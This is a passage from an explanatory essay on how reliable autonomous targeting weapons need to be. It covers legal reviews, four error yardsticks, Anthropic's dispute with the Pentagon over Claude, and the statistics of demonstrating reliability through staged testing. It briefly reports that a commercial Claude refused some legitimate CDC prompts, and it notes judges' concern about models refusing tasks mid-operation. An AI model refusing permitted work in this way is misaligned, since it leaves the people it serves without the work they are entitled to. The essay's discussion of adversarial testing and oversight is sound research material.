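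The law sets no minimum reliability percentage for the reviewers to apply, however. Armies lawfully use artillery that scatters its shells, so a weapon does not become illegal just because it sometimes hits the wrong thing. If a weapon falls in the wide range between plainly indiscriminate and plainly acceptable, lawyers can approve it with conditions, for example that nobody use the drone near towns. Those conditions may protect civilians more than the approval does, if they reach the commander.

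Article 36 does not require a state to disclose its reviews, so one government cannot easily check how strict another has been. A state could treat software that recommends targets as a means or method of warfare and review it under Article 36, but the American directive requires legal reviews only for weapon systems.

### Four yardsticks for acceptable error

Whoever sets the drone's required reliability figure could start from the performance of a trained person. That requires data on how often trained crews misidentify vehicles from the same images, with the same time to decide and under similar stress. Such data are expensive to collect, and a crew tested in a quiet laboratory sets a much higher standard than one on its third night without sleep. The crew may also have options the drone lacks, such as waiting or asking for another camera angle.

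Even a fair comparison of error rates can mislead, because software operates at a different scale. Suppose ten crews each examine 20 civilian vehicles a day and mislabel 5% of them, making ten errors. If 500 drones each examine 20 and mislabel 4%, their error rate is lower, but they make 400 errors. The drones also share one model, so if one mislabels a trailer, the rest will probably make the same mistake that day, whereas different crews tend to make different mistakes.

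Another option is to require the drone to do better than the weapon it replaces. This has some appeal, since withholding an imperfect drone doesn't help civilians if the army keeps shelling the area with something worse. The comparison needs a record of whom and what the old weapon hit by mistake, and armies learn only of errors that somebody reports and investigates. The result can also depend on which weapon the drone is compared with, since it may look excellent beside unguided artillery and poor beside a drone with a human pilot. The army may also use the drone where it would never have used the old weapon. If commanders refused to shell a village because artillery was too inaccurate, each drone attack there adds risk, even if the drone is safer per attack.

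The effect of a fixed maximum rate of wrongful attack depends heavily on what the rate is a share of. Suppose the drone attacks everything it labels a tank, recognises 90 of 100 tanks, and may make at most one wrongful attack in every hundred. That limit allows about 0.9 wrongful attacks alongside the 90 correct ones. If there are 900 civilian vehicles in the area, the drone may misidentify about 1 in 1,000 of them. In a busier district with 9,900 civilian vehicles, it may misidentify only about 1 in 11,000, and demonstrating a rate that low takes many trials. Capping the share of civilian vehicles misidentified at 1 in 1,000 would be simpler to test, but roughly one attack in ten in the busier district would then hit a civilian vehicle.

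People also have to agree on what counts as wrongful. The 2023 directive changed the definition of an unintended engagement, a change the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) called potentially troublesome. The definition leaves out harm to bystanders that is lawful and consistent with the commander's intent, so two commanders with different intentions could score the same strike differently, and the more permissive one would report a lower error rate.

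The remaining option, a limit that varies with place and target, fits the directive's wording best because the consequences of an error vary in the same way. The original drone recognises 90% of tanks and mislabels 5% of civilian vehicles. In a stretch of desert with 50 tanks and five civilian vehicles, about one in 180 of its attacks would be wrongful. In the busier district, where it produces 495 false positives, more than four in five would be. A commander might reasonably allow the same drone, with the same test scores, in the desert and forbid it in the district.

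A varying limit requires the most data. Testers have to measure performance separately for each kind of terrain and target, and the commander needs a recent estimate of how many civilians are present. Such estimates go out of date when refugees start moving along a road, and a commander under pressure has an incentive to understate the number. Still, a varying limit looks like the best of the four for weapons that search for targets on land, particularly if it includes a ceiling, applied everywhere, on the share of attacks that are wrongful. The two risk levels in the Senate's defence bill would be a crude step toward such a limit.

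### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also set limits by refusing to sell a system for certain uses. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude, its language model, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

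In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, negotiated for the department. Under the directive, he also oversees the setting of reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons.

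Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons today. Without proper oversight, he wrote, such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, and the guardrails they needed did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but it had not accepted. In a January email to the department, he said the proposed limits were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' capabilities and failure modes.

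A developer probably sees more of its model's failures than any single customer, so its judgement deserves weight. But Amodei compared Claude with a trained human without giving an error rate for Claude or for soldiers, and he named no test result that would change the company's position. His limit was as unquantified as the directive's "sufficient standard". Still, those who want to use a weapon normally have to show that it works.

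The department's reply was mostly about authority. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic had expected officials to phone in real time for permission to make an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department's position, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

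This is a serious objection to a supplier's veto, since an army cannot sensibly plan an operation that may depend on a phone call to a company. But "any lawful use" sets no standard for reliability. The law of war specifies no acceptable error rate, and the tests and reviews in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, which the department can waive or rewrite. If it did, a contract limited only by law would allow the newly permitted uses without further negotiation. The Arms Control Association took the January order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

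### The blacklisting and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Department of Defense and others six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One of them defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

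Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) recounts in its brief in the other case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the department to designate the company after its refusal, and rejected the retaliation claim.

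Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon, but their disagreement bears on testing. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority in Washington, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. In the California case, the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The concern and the evidence could both be right if the danger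 is that the model itself refuses a task because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

Testers can measure refusals of this kind by giving the model realistic military tasks and counting how often it declines. Much of the process for doing this already exists. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the department evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real applications and compare its behaviour with that of baseline models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. The government's record contained no explanation of why these evaluations would miss hidden biases or a decline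 in performance.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the appeals hearing in May suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with distrust of the vendor, was enough to justify the department's action. Unpredictability is also a reason not to let any company's language model choose targets. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, so changing supplier would not remove the problem.

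### The ban on disabling deployed models

The White House memorandum of June 2026 restricts what suppliers can do after delivery. National security agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the termination requirement as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

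The ban on unapproved changes helps testers, because their results would be worthless if a supplier quietly replaced the model. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the ban also stops a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own authority, even if it has safety concerns about the model's use. If the supplier finds after delivery that the model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, it can warn the government, but officials decide whether to stop using the model. The memorandum sets no deadline for their decision and does not require suppliers to report such faults.

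A supplier can still decline to sell, but its refusal matters less when the department can buy elsewhere, and the memorandum calls for models from several vendors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was once the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, and that the department has since signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. One company's refusal keeps its own model out of a weapon but does not set a minimum standard for other companies' models.

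The decision therefore returns to the department, which is under orders to rewrite the directive. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego asked how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from targeting software's recommendations (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked what safeguards would protect civilians if the new rules shortened testing or sped up fielding. None of his six questions asked what error rate the department would accept.

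### Prohibition or national review

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war and promotes the law of war, would take some of these decisions away from individual governments. In May 2021 it called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that whoever orders an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and judge whether the expected harm is excessive, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. If the user also cannot predict how the weapon will respond to its surroundings, they cannot make these legally required judgements, and the effects may be indiscriminate. The problem is worse with machine learning when even the developer cannot explain why a model labelled something a target.

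On this view, an unpredictable weapon is unacceptable even if its average score is good. A commander who knows that the drone errs once in 200 attacks still does not know whether it will err in today's attack, beside a school and in fog. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring human supervision and limiting the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. These rules would in effect write into law a version of the limit that varies with place and target. Human Rights Watch, which also wants a treaty, has urged the United States in the meantime to make its reviews under the directive transparent and to limit the use of waivers.

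States that favour testing and national review reply that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology they use. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with existing law, and manage the rest through national measures such as testing, training and legal review. American diplomats have also argued that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate, so a broad prohibition could lead to more deaths. Predictability is also a matter of degree. Nobody can say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but tests show how widely shells scatter, and commanders plan accordingly.

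The artillery comparison works well for a frozen classifier in conditions that testers have sampled well. It is weaker for a weapon facing an enemy who deliberately creates new conditions, because the spread of past results is then a poor guide to the next one. Much of the disagreement is about how often wars produce such conditions, and whether governments can be trusted to admit when they do in reviews that nobody else sees.

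On paper the two sides are closer than this suggests. The American directive requires designers to use technologies that are appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023) noted that this requirement was new in the 2023 version, and that deep neural networks often have trouble meeting such demands. The experts whose work CNAS summarises advised states to follow the precautionary principle until they had more experience with military AI, and to consider which testing practices could go into a binding or political agreement. Their 22 recommended practices do not include an error rate.

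Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and in November 2026 they decided to begin drafting rules. The expert group's mandate there is to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. If the drafters require weapons to be "sufficiently" predictable, each state will have to decide what that means, much as the Pentagon does now. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search would be easier to check, because an outside investigator could compare them with the site of a strike without seeing secret test data.

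## What a given number of trials can prove

A limit on wrongful attacks is useful only if testers can show that a weapon stays within it. Suppose the army allows its imaginary drone to misidentify at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Testers must decide how many civilian vehicles to show the drone, and how many mistakes to tolerate, before they accept it. They can work this out with basic probability if the trials are independent of one another and resemble the conditions of use, but meeting those two requirements is the hardest part.

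### Trials without a failure

Let R be the reliability that testers want to show. Here it is 99.9%, which means that the drone correctly leaves alone 999 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. A drone with exactly this reliability gets one vehicle right with probability R, two in a row with probability R × R, and n in a row with probability Rⁿ. A worse drone is less likely to manage it. If testers choose n so that Rⁿ is no more than 5%, a drone below the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing, and they say that a pass shows the reliability with 95% confidence. For any confidence C they need Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives

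n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For R = 0.999 and C = 0.95, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the drone must get 2,995 vehicles right without a mistake. Jose (2023) calls the formula the success run theorem and describes it as one of the commonest ways to justify a sample size in pass-or-fail testing.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
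|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Dividing three by the tolerable failure rate gives nearly the same numbers as the middle column. Testers would need about 33,000 vehicles for the limit of 1 in 11,000 that might suit a district full of civilian traffic.

A test with 95% confidence gives a substandard drone design at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the designs that pass may be substandard. Suppose 100 companies submit designs, of which ten never make a mistake and 90 fall just short of the standard. All ten good designs pass, and so do about 5% of the others, which is four or five designs. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore substandard.

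A test that allows no failures can also reject good weapons. A drone that is 99.5% reliable makes half as many mistakes as a 99% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. A 99.9% reliable drone has a 74% chance. Allowing one mistake raises the number of trials needed to 473, but the 99.9% reliable drone then passes 92% of the time. SARS's *Reliability Demonstration*, part of a defence reliability manual, notes that a wrong decision can hurt either the producer or the consumer, and tells planners to agree on both risks in advance.

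Some programmes accept less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that must average 100 hours between failures. Under a "three times rule", testers fly it for 300 hours and pass it if it fails no more than once. A pass shows with 80% confidence that the aircraft meets the requirement, so an aircraft that averages just under 100 hours passes about one time in five. An aircraft that averages 200 hours, the programme's more ambitious objective, fails the test 44% of the time.

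### Repeating the same scenario

Suppose testers run 300 trials but set up only 30 scenarios, flying the drone ten times in each. If it correctly ignores a lorry beside a barn on the first flight, it will probably do so on the next nine, and those flights add little. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With m trials in each scenario and a correlation ρ between their results, n trials are worth about

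n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of zero means that repeats are as informative as new scenarios, and a correlation of one means that they add nothing. At 0.5, the 300 trials are worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55. If the drone makes no mistakes, testers have shown a reliability of a little under 95%, not 99%. The correction is approximate, but the loss is real. Testers also cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because the results do not vary, so they have to assume a value. They would do better to fly once in each of 300 different scenarios, though that costs far more than flying ten times past the same barn.

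*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons to expect failures to cluster. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that receives one is likely to receive more. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause others, and conditions can become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Salako and Zhao found that assuming that trials are independent sometimes makes a claim too optimistic and sometimes does no harm. In certain cases, a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long perfect run could also mean that the trials were all much alike and none had reached the difficult inputs.

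### When targets are rare

An officer can't judge how far to trust an alert from the error rate alone, even if it was measured accurately, because a smaller share of alerts is correct when targets are rare, as happened with the drone in the busier district. If 1% of 10,000 objects are targets and the software classifies 95% of both targets and non-targets correctly, it raises 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alerts are correct.

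Testers can also work backwards from the proportion of correct alerts a commander wants. If it is nine in ten, the 95 true alerts allow about 10.6 false ones, a misidentification rate of roughly 1 in 940. To demonstrate that rate, testers need about 2,800 non-targets without a mistake. If 99 alerts in 100 must be correct, they need about 31,000. A range trial with 50 tanks and ten lorries would therefore be badly designed. Even if the drone ignored all ten lorries, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it misidentifies fewer than 26% of lorries.

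A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the software's. Suppose an officer reviews every alert and is also right 95% of the time on both kinds of object. About 90 true alerts and 25 false ones pass the review, and the share that is correct rises from 16% to 78%. But an irrigation pipe on a trailer that looks like a gun barrel to the software may look like one to the officer too, and automation bias, the tendency to trust the software's output, makes such shared errors more likely. The true share will therefore be somewhere between 16% and 78%.

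### Retesting until a weapon passes

A weapon that is 90% reliable has a 35% chance of hitting ten times in ten shots. If the testers may repeat the whole test after a failure, up to three attempts in all, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.65³, or 72%, even though the weapon has not improved. Ten hits in a row normally show a reliability of at least 74% at 95% confidence, but this lower bound falls to about 67% if the testers were prepared to try three times. Someone who reads only the report of the successful attempt cannot make that correction.

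Explaining away failures has much the same effect. If a scoring conference can reclassify one miss as an invalid trial, the 90% reliable weapon passes on its first attempt 74% of the time. Testers can guard against both practices by setting the rules for invalid trials beforehand and reporting every shot from every attempt. A new attempt is reasonable if engineers have changed the weapon, but it then tests a different weapon.

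### The 1993 case against proving software by testing

An army could run some of the trials in the table. Two papers from 1993 dealt with software that has to be so reliable that no one could test it enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which are allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

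Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways around this. One is to fix faults as they are found, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to predict later rates. In an earlier experiment, fixing faults had cut one program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.08%. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

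The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program received a million inputs each, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. No feasible test could rule out rare joint failures, so nobody can check the assumption of independence that the calculation depends on.

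Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program who watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, after the drone completes 60 engagements without a failure, the observer can expect another 60 without one with only 50% confidence, and can be 95% confident in only about the next three.

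They also explained why debugging brings diminishing returns. Engineers first remove the faults that show up often. The rest take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can have high confidence in it.

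These arguments only partly apply to the drone. Nobody requires a munition to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. They later denied, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. That limit depends on the system and the budget.

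Butler and Finelli allow an exception that also favours recognition software. A system that handles few inputs in service, but that testers can run quickly, may be testable even at extreme levels of reliability. If it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take 16 days. A drone that chooses among a few dozen vehicles on each flight is closer to this case than an autopilot that corrects the wings ten times a second. A computer can classify 30,000 stored pictures in minutes, but collecting pictures of 30,000 different vehicles, labelling them correctly and checking that the vehicles resemble those in the next war takes much longer. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about simulation in 2011, arguing that once computing is cheap, the main doubts are whether the test equipment is sound and whether testers know the right answers.

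*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation authorities ask manufacturers to show that they followed good practice, but do not require statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator wants both evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, and it usually applies this approach to systems backed by other layers of protection. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, like the aviation approach, sets no numerical requirement, but a munition that has begun its dive has no backup comparable to a nuclear plant's second shutdown system.

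### Counting earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a weapon before its trials, from its design, laboratory results and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them turn this knowledge into a starting probability that the weapon is good enough, then revise it as trial results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini favoured this approach in 1993 but thought it would help only modestly. For instance, if a company's methods have produced four reliable systems in four attempts, their formula gives only a five in six chance that the fifth will be reliable.

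The usual objection is that assessors can choose a starting belief that gives the answer they want. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only how confident they are, before the trials, that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits their statement.

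The main example is the self-driving car. Under the classical rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if assessors are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if they are only 10% confident of this.

The same formula gives more manageable numbers for the drone. Suppose assessors are 90% confident before the trials that it misidentifies no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000. They then need 830 vehicles without a mistake, rather than 2,995, to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need about 5,700. In this calculation, the 95% is the probability that the drone meets the standard, given the assessors' initial beliefs.

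So the reply to the 1993 papers succeeds if the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car maker could justify it with a simple, separate safety system that stops the car, because engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. A munition can have a similar system for part of its job, such as a clock and a position check that prevent it from attacking outside a set time and area. But no simple device can check whether a vehicle is a tank, or the drone would not need the recognition model. The prior evidence is therefore stronger for where and when the munition attacks than for what it attacks.

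Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further use a record of safe operation can support. If assessors start out 92% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, then after a period of safe use they can be 95% confident that it will have no accident over five times as much further use. If they start out only 50% confident, they can be 95% confident over just a fifth as much use as the system has already had. Nobody could sensibly claim even 50% confidence that a model trained to recognise vehicles will never make a mistake, so the method supports very little further use of the drone.

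### New models, adapting enemies and shared faults

All these calculations assume that the drone used in war is the same as the one tested, which is no longer true if it has been retrained. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its maker updated the software. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and it needs no more. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original car needed. This is because the evidence for the new version's safety depends on a comparison they only partly believe, whereas they had strong direct evidence for the old version's design.

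For a retrained classifier, even 80% may be too high. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to reuse reliability data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component, because engineers cannot explain what has changed inside the model. Extra pictures of snow might teach the drone to recognise tanks in winter but also make it mistake hay bales for turrets. The National Academies therefore want testers to evaluate a retrained model in both the old conditions and the new. Testers can do this cheaply for recognition alone by using stored pictures, but the live trials have to start again unless someone can show that the change does not affect them.

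More of the old evidence still counts when a frozen model moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the case of a self-driving car that has operated through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessors are 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. Under that assumption, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace about 120 in the new one, and adding more old evidence soon stops helping. The paper leaves software updates to future work. An army moving its drone from desert to farmland could not count on even this much, since it has every reason to think that the new place is harder.

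An adapting enemy causes a deeper problem. The zero-failure rule works because testers sample conditions at random from those the weapon will meet, but an enemy chooses conditions to defeat the weapon. Suppose the drone misidentified none of 3,000 lorries in testing, and the enemy then discovers that a certain pattern of netting makes the drone mistake a lorry for a tank half the time. If the enemy puts the netting on one civilian lorry in ten, to draw fire away from its armour, the misidentification rate rises to 5%. The 3,000 trials included no lorries with this netting, so they provide no evidence about how often the drone would misidentify them.

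Testers can hire people to attack the model and look for such patterns. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this adversarial testing and warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Adversarial testing is good at finding weaknesses, but it cannot provide an error rate. If testers find three bad patterns in a month, they still don't know how many remain or how soon the enemy will find one.

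Using thousands of copies of one model adds another difficulty, because they can all fail in the same conditions. Suppose a drone misidentifies one civilian vehicle in ten when there is wet snow on the ground, which happens one day in 100, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average error rate is 1 in 1,000, just at the limit. If 500 of these drones each examine 20 civilian vehicles a day, they average ten errors a day, but all the errors fall on the snowy days, about 1,000 on each. Trials in any other weather, however many, would not reveal the problem.

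Running many copies of a system collects evidence faster, but it also raises the chance that at least one will fail in a given period. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even with a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years have about a 10% chance of at least one. Bishop and colleagues found that past results provide reassurance for a shorter time when a fleet is growing. In their example, a year without an accident gives 95% confidence that there will be none during five times as much further use. A fleet of constant size takes five years to reach that amount of use, but a fleet that grows at a steady rate takes less than a year and a half.

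### A staged plan for an anti-vehicle munition

Suppose an army wants a munition that searches a marked area of open farmland by day and attacks armoured vehicles. At first an operator would approve each target, and later the munition would attack without approval. The army requires it to recognise at least 90% of tanks and to misidentify no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. The plan below is invented, but its numbers follow from the rules above. At every stage, testers count failures from all attempts and decide in advance what makes a trial invalid.

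| Stage | Threshold for moving on | Rollback trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | At most 2 misidentifications among 6,300 different civilian vehicles; at least 280 of 300 tanks recognised | A third misidentification, or test pictures found in the training data: retrain, then test on new pictures |
| Simulation | 3,000 different missions with no attack outside the permitted area or time | One such attack: redesign. Live results that the simulator failed to predict: correct it and repeat |
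| Live trials | 60 different scenarios with no wrongful attack | One wrongful attack: back to recorded data after the repair |
| Supervised use | At most 2 misidentifications among 6,300 civilian vehicles in the field; 29 crews out of 29 reject a planted error | A third misidentification, or an attack on a civilian vehicle: withdraw the munition and return to recorded data |
| Monitored use | Before each doubling of scale, enough clean results to halve the rate shown so far | One attack on a civilian vehicle, a new decoy, or lost recordings from more than 5% of flights: back to supervised use. A new model: back to recorded data |

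For the recorded data, testers use an independent test dataset with one picture per vehicle, so that near-identical frames do not inflate the count. If the munition makes at most two mistakes on 6,300 vehicles, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. This test is fairer to a good design than one that requires 2,995 vehicles without a mistake, because a munition with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000 has an 87% chance of passing. The result applies to the mixture of pictures as a whole, so if the army wants the same assurance separately for rain, low sun and dust, it needs 6,300 vehicles in each condition.

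Simulation covers the rest of the system, including navigation, lost radio links and the devices that end an attack when time runs out. The 3,000 clean missions show 99.9% reliability inside the simulator. Because simulated and real performance can differ measurably, the testers record the simulator's predictions before the live trials and compare them with the results afterwards. They also use the simulator to search for patterns that fool the model. They respond to any pattern they find with a repair or a limit on use, and do not count it in the error rate.

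The live trials use munitions without warheads against real vehicles, each time in a different place with a different arrangement of tanks, lorries and decoys. A programme might afford roughly sixty. Sixty trials without a wrongful attack show only that the munition avoids wrongful attacks in about 95% of engagements, far below 99.9%. The trials are mainly useful for catching a serious mismatch between the earlier stages and the real world. A munition that makes a wrongful attack in 5% of engagements has less than a 5% chance of passing all sixty, but one that does so in 2% has a 30% chance. If the testers want to allow one wrongful attack, they must plan 93 trials from the start.

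During supervised use, the software records its choice before the operator sees the target, and reviewers later check both the software's choice and the operator's. Otherwise a careful operator's corrections would hide a poor model's errors. The reviewers examine every vehicle that the software labels a target and, in sample areas, every vehicle that it passes over. In exercises, trainers give each of 29 crews one wrong recommendation. If all 29 reject it, the trainers have shown that crews catch at least 90% of errors like the planted ones.

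At five munitions a day, each examining 20 civilian vehicles, operators would need 63 days to reach 6,300. The Department of Defense wants vendors' newest AI models in use within 30 days, less than half that time. With the Bayesian method and 90% confidence from the earlier stages, 830 vehicles examined without an error would be enough, and the army could finish in nine days. The plan does not use this smaller number because that confidence would come mostly from pictures and simulation, and this stage is meant to test whether those results were reliable.

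*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends a similar trade-off for cars. A company may deploy with less statistical confidence if it has engineered the car rigorously, tested it as far as practicable and committed to strict monitoring on the road. This trade-off is harder to defend for a weapon. Civilians in the area bear the risk without any say, and an army often cannot inspect a wreck behind enemy lines, whereas a car company learns of nearly every serious crash. The plan therefore requires an operator's approval until the field count is complete.

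In monitored use, the munition attacks without approval for each target, and an operator can call off the attack while the link lasts. The army starts with the same five munitions a day. At a misidentification rate of 1 in 1,000, they could attack a civilian vehicle about once every ten days, and a senior official must either accept that figure openly or keep the munition under supervision. To double the number of flights without raising the expected harm, the army must show a rate of 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake, or 60 days. An army that used 500 munitions a day and wanted no more than one such error a month would have to show a rate of 1 in 300,000, which takes about 900,000 vehicles in a row without a mistake. Butler and Finelli's objection does apply to the munition at this scale.

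The records also have to distinguish the two kinds of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count a classifier's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For the munition, each record should include the software version, the pictures, the label, the conditions and the later verdict on what the vehicle was. That verdict is hard to reach, because an attack may destroy the evidence and nobody may check a vehicle that the munition ignored. Flights without a verdict cannot count toward the 6,000.

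Because every copy runs the same model, a confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle suspends autonomous attacks by all copies, not just those in the district where it happened. The order has to reach units within hours, because in the wet snow example a review at the end of each day would come after the thousandth error.

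## What controlled trials of military AI have found

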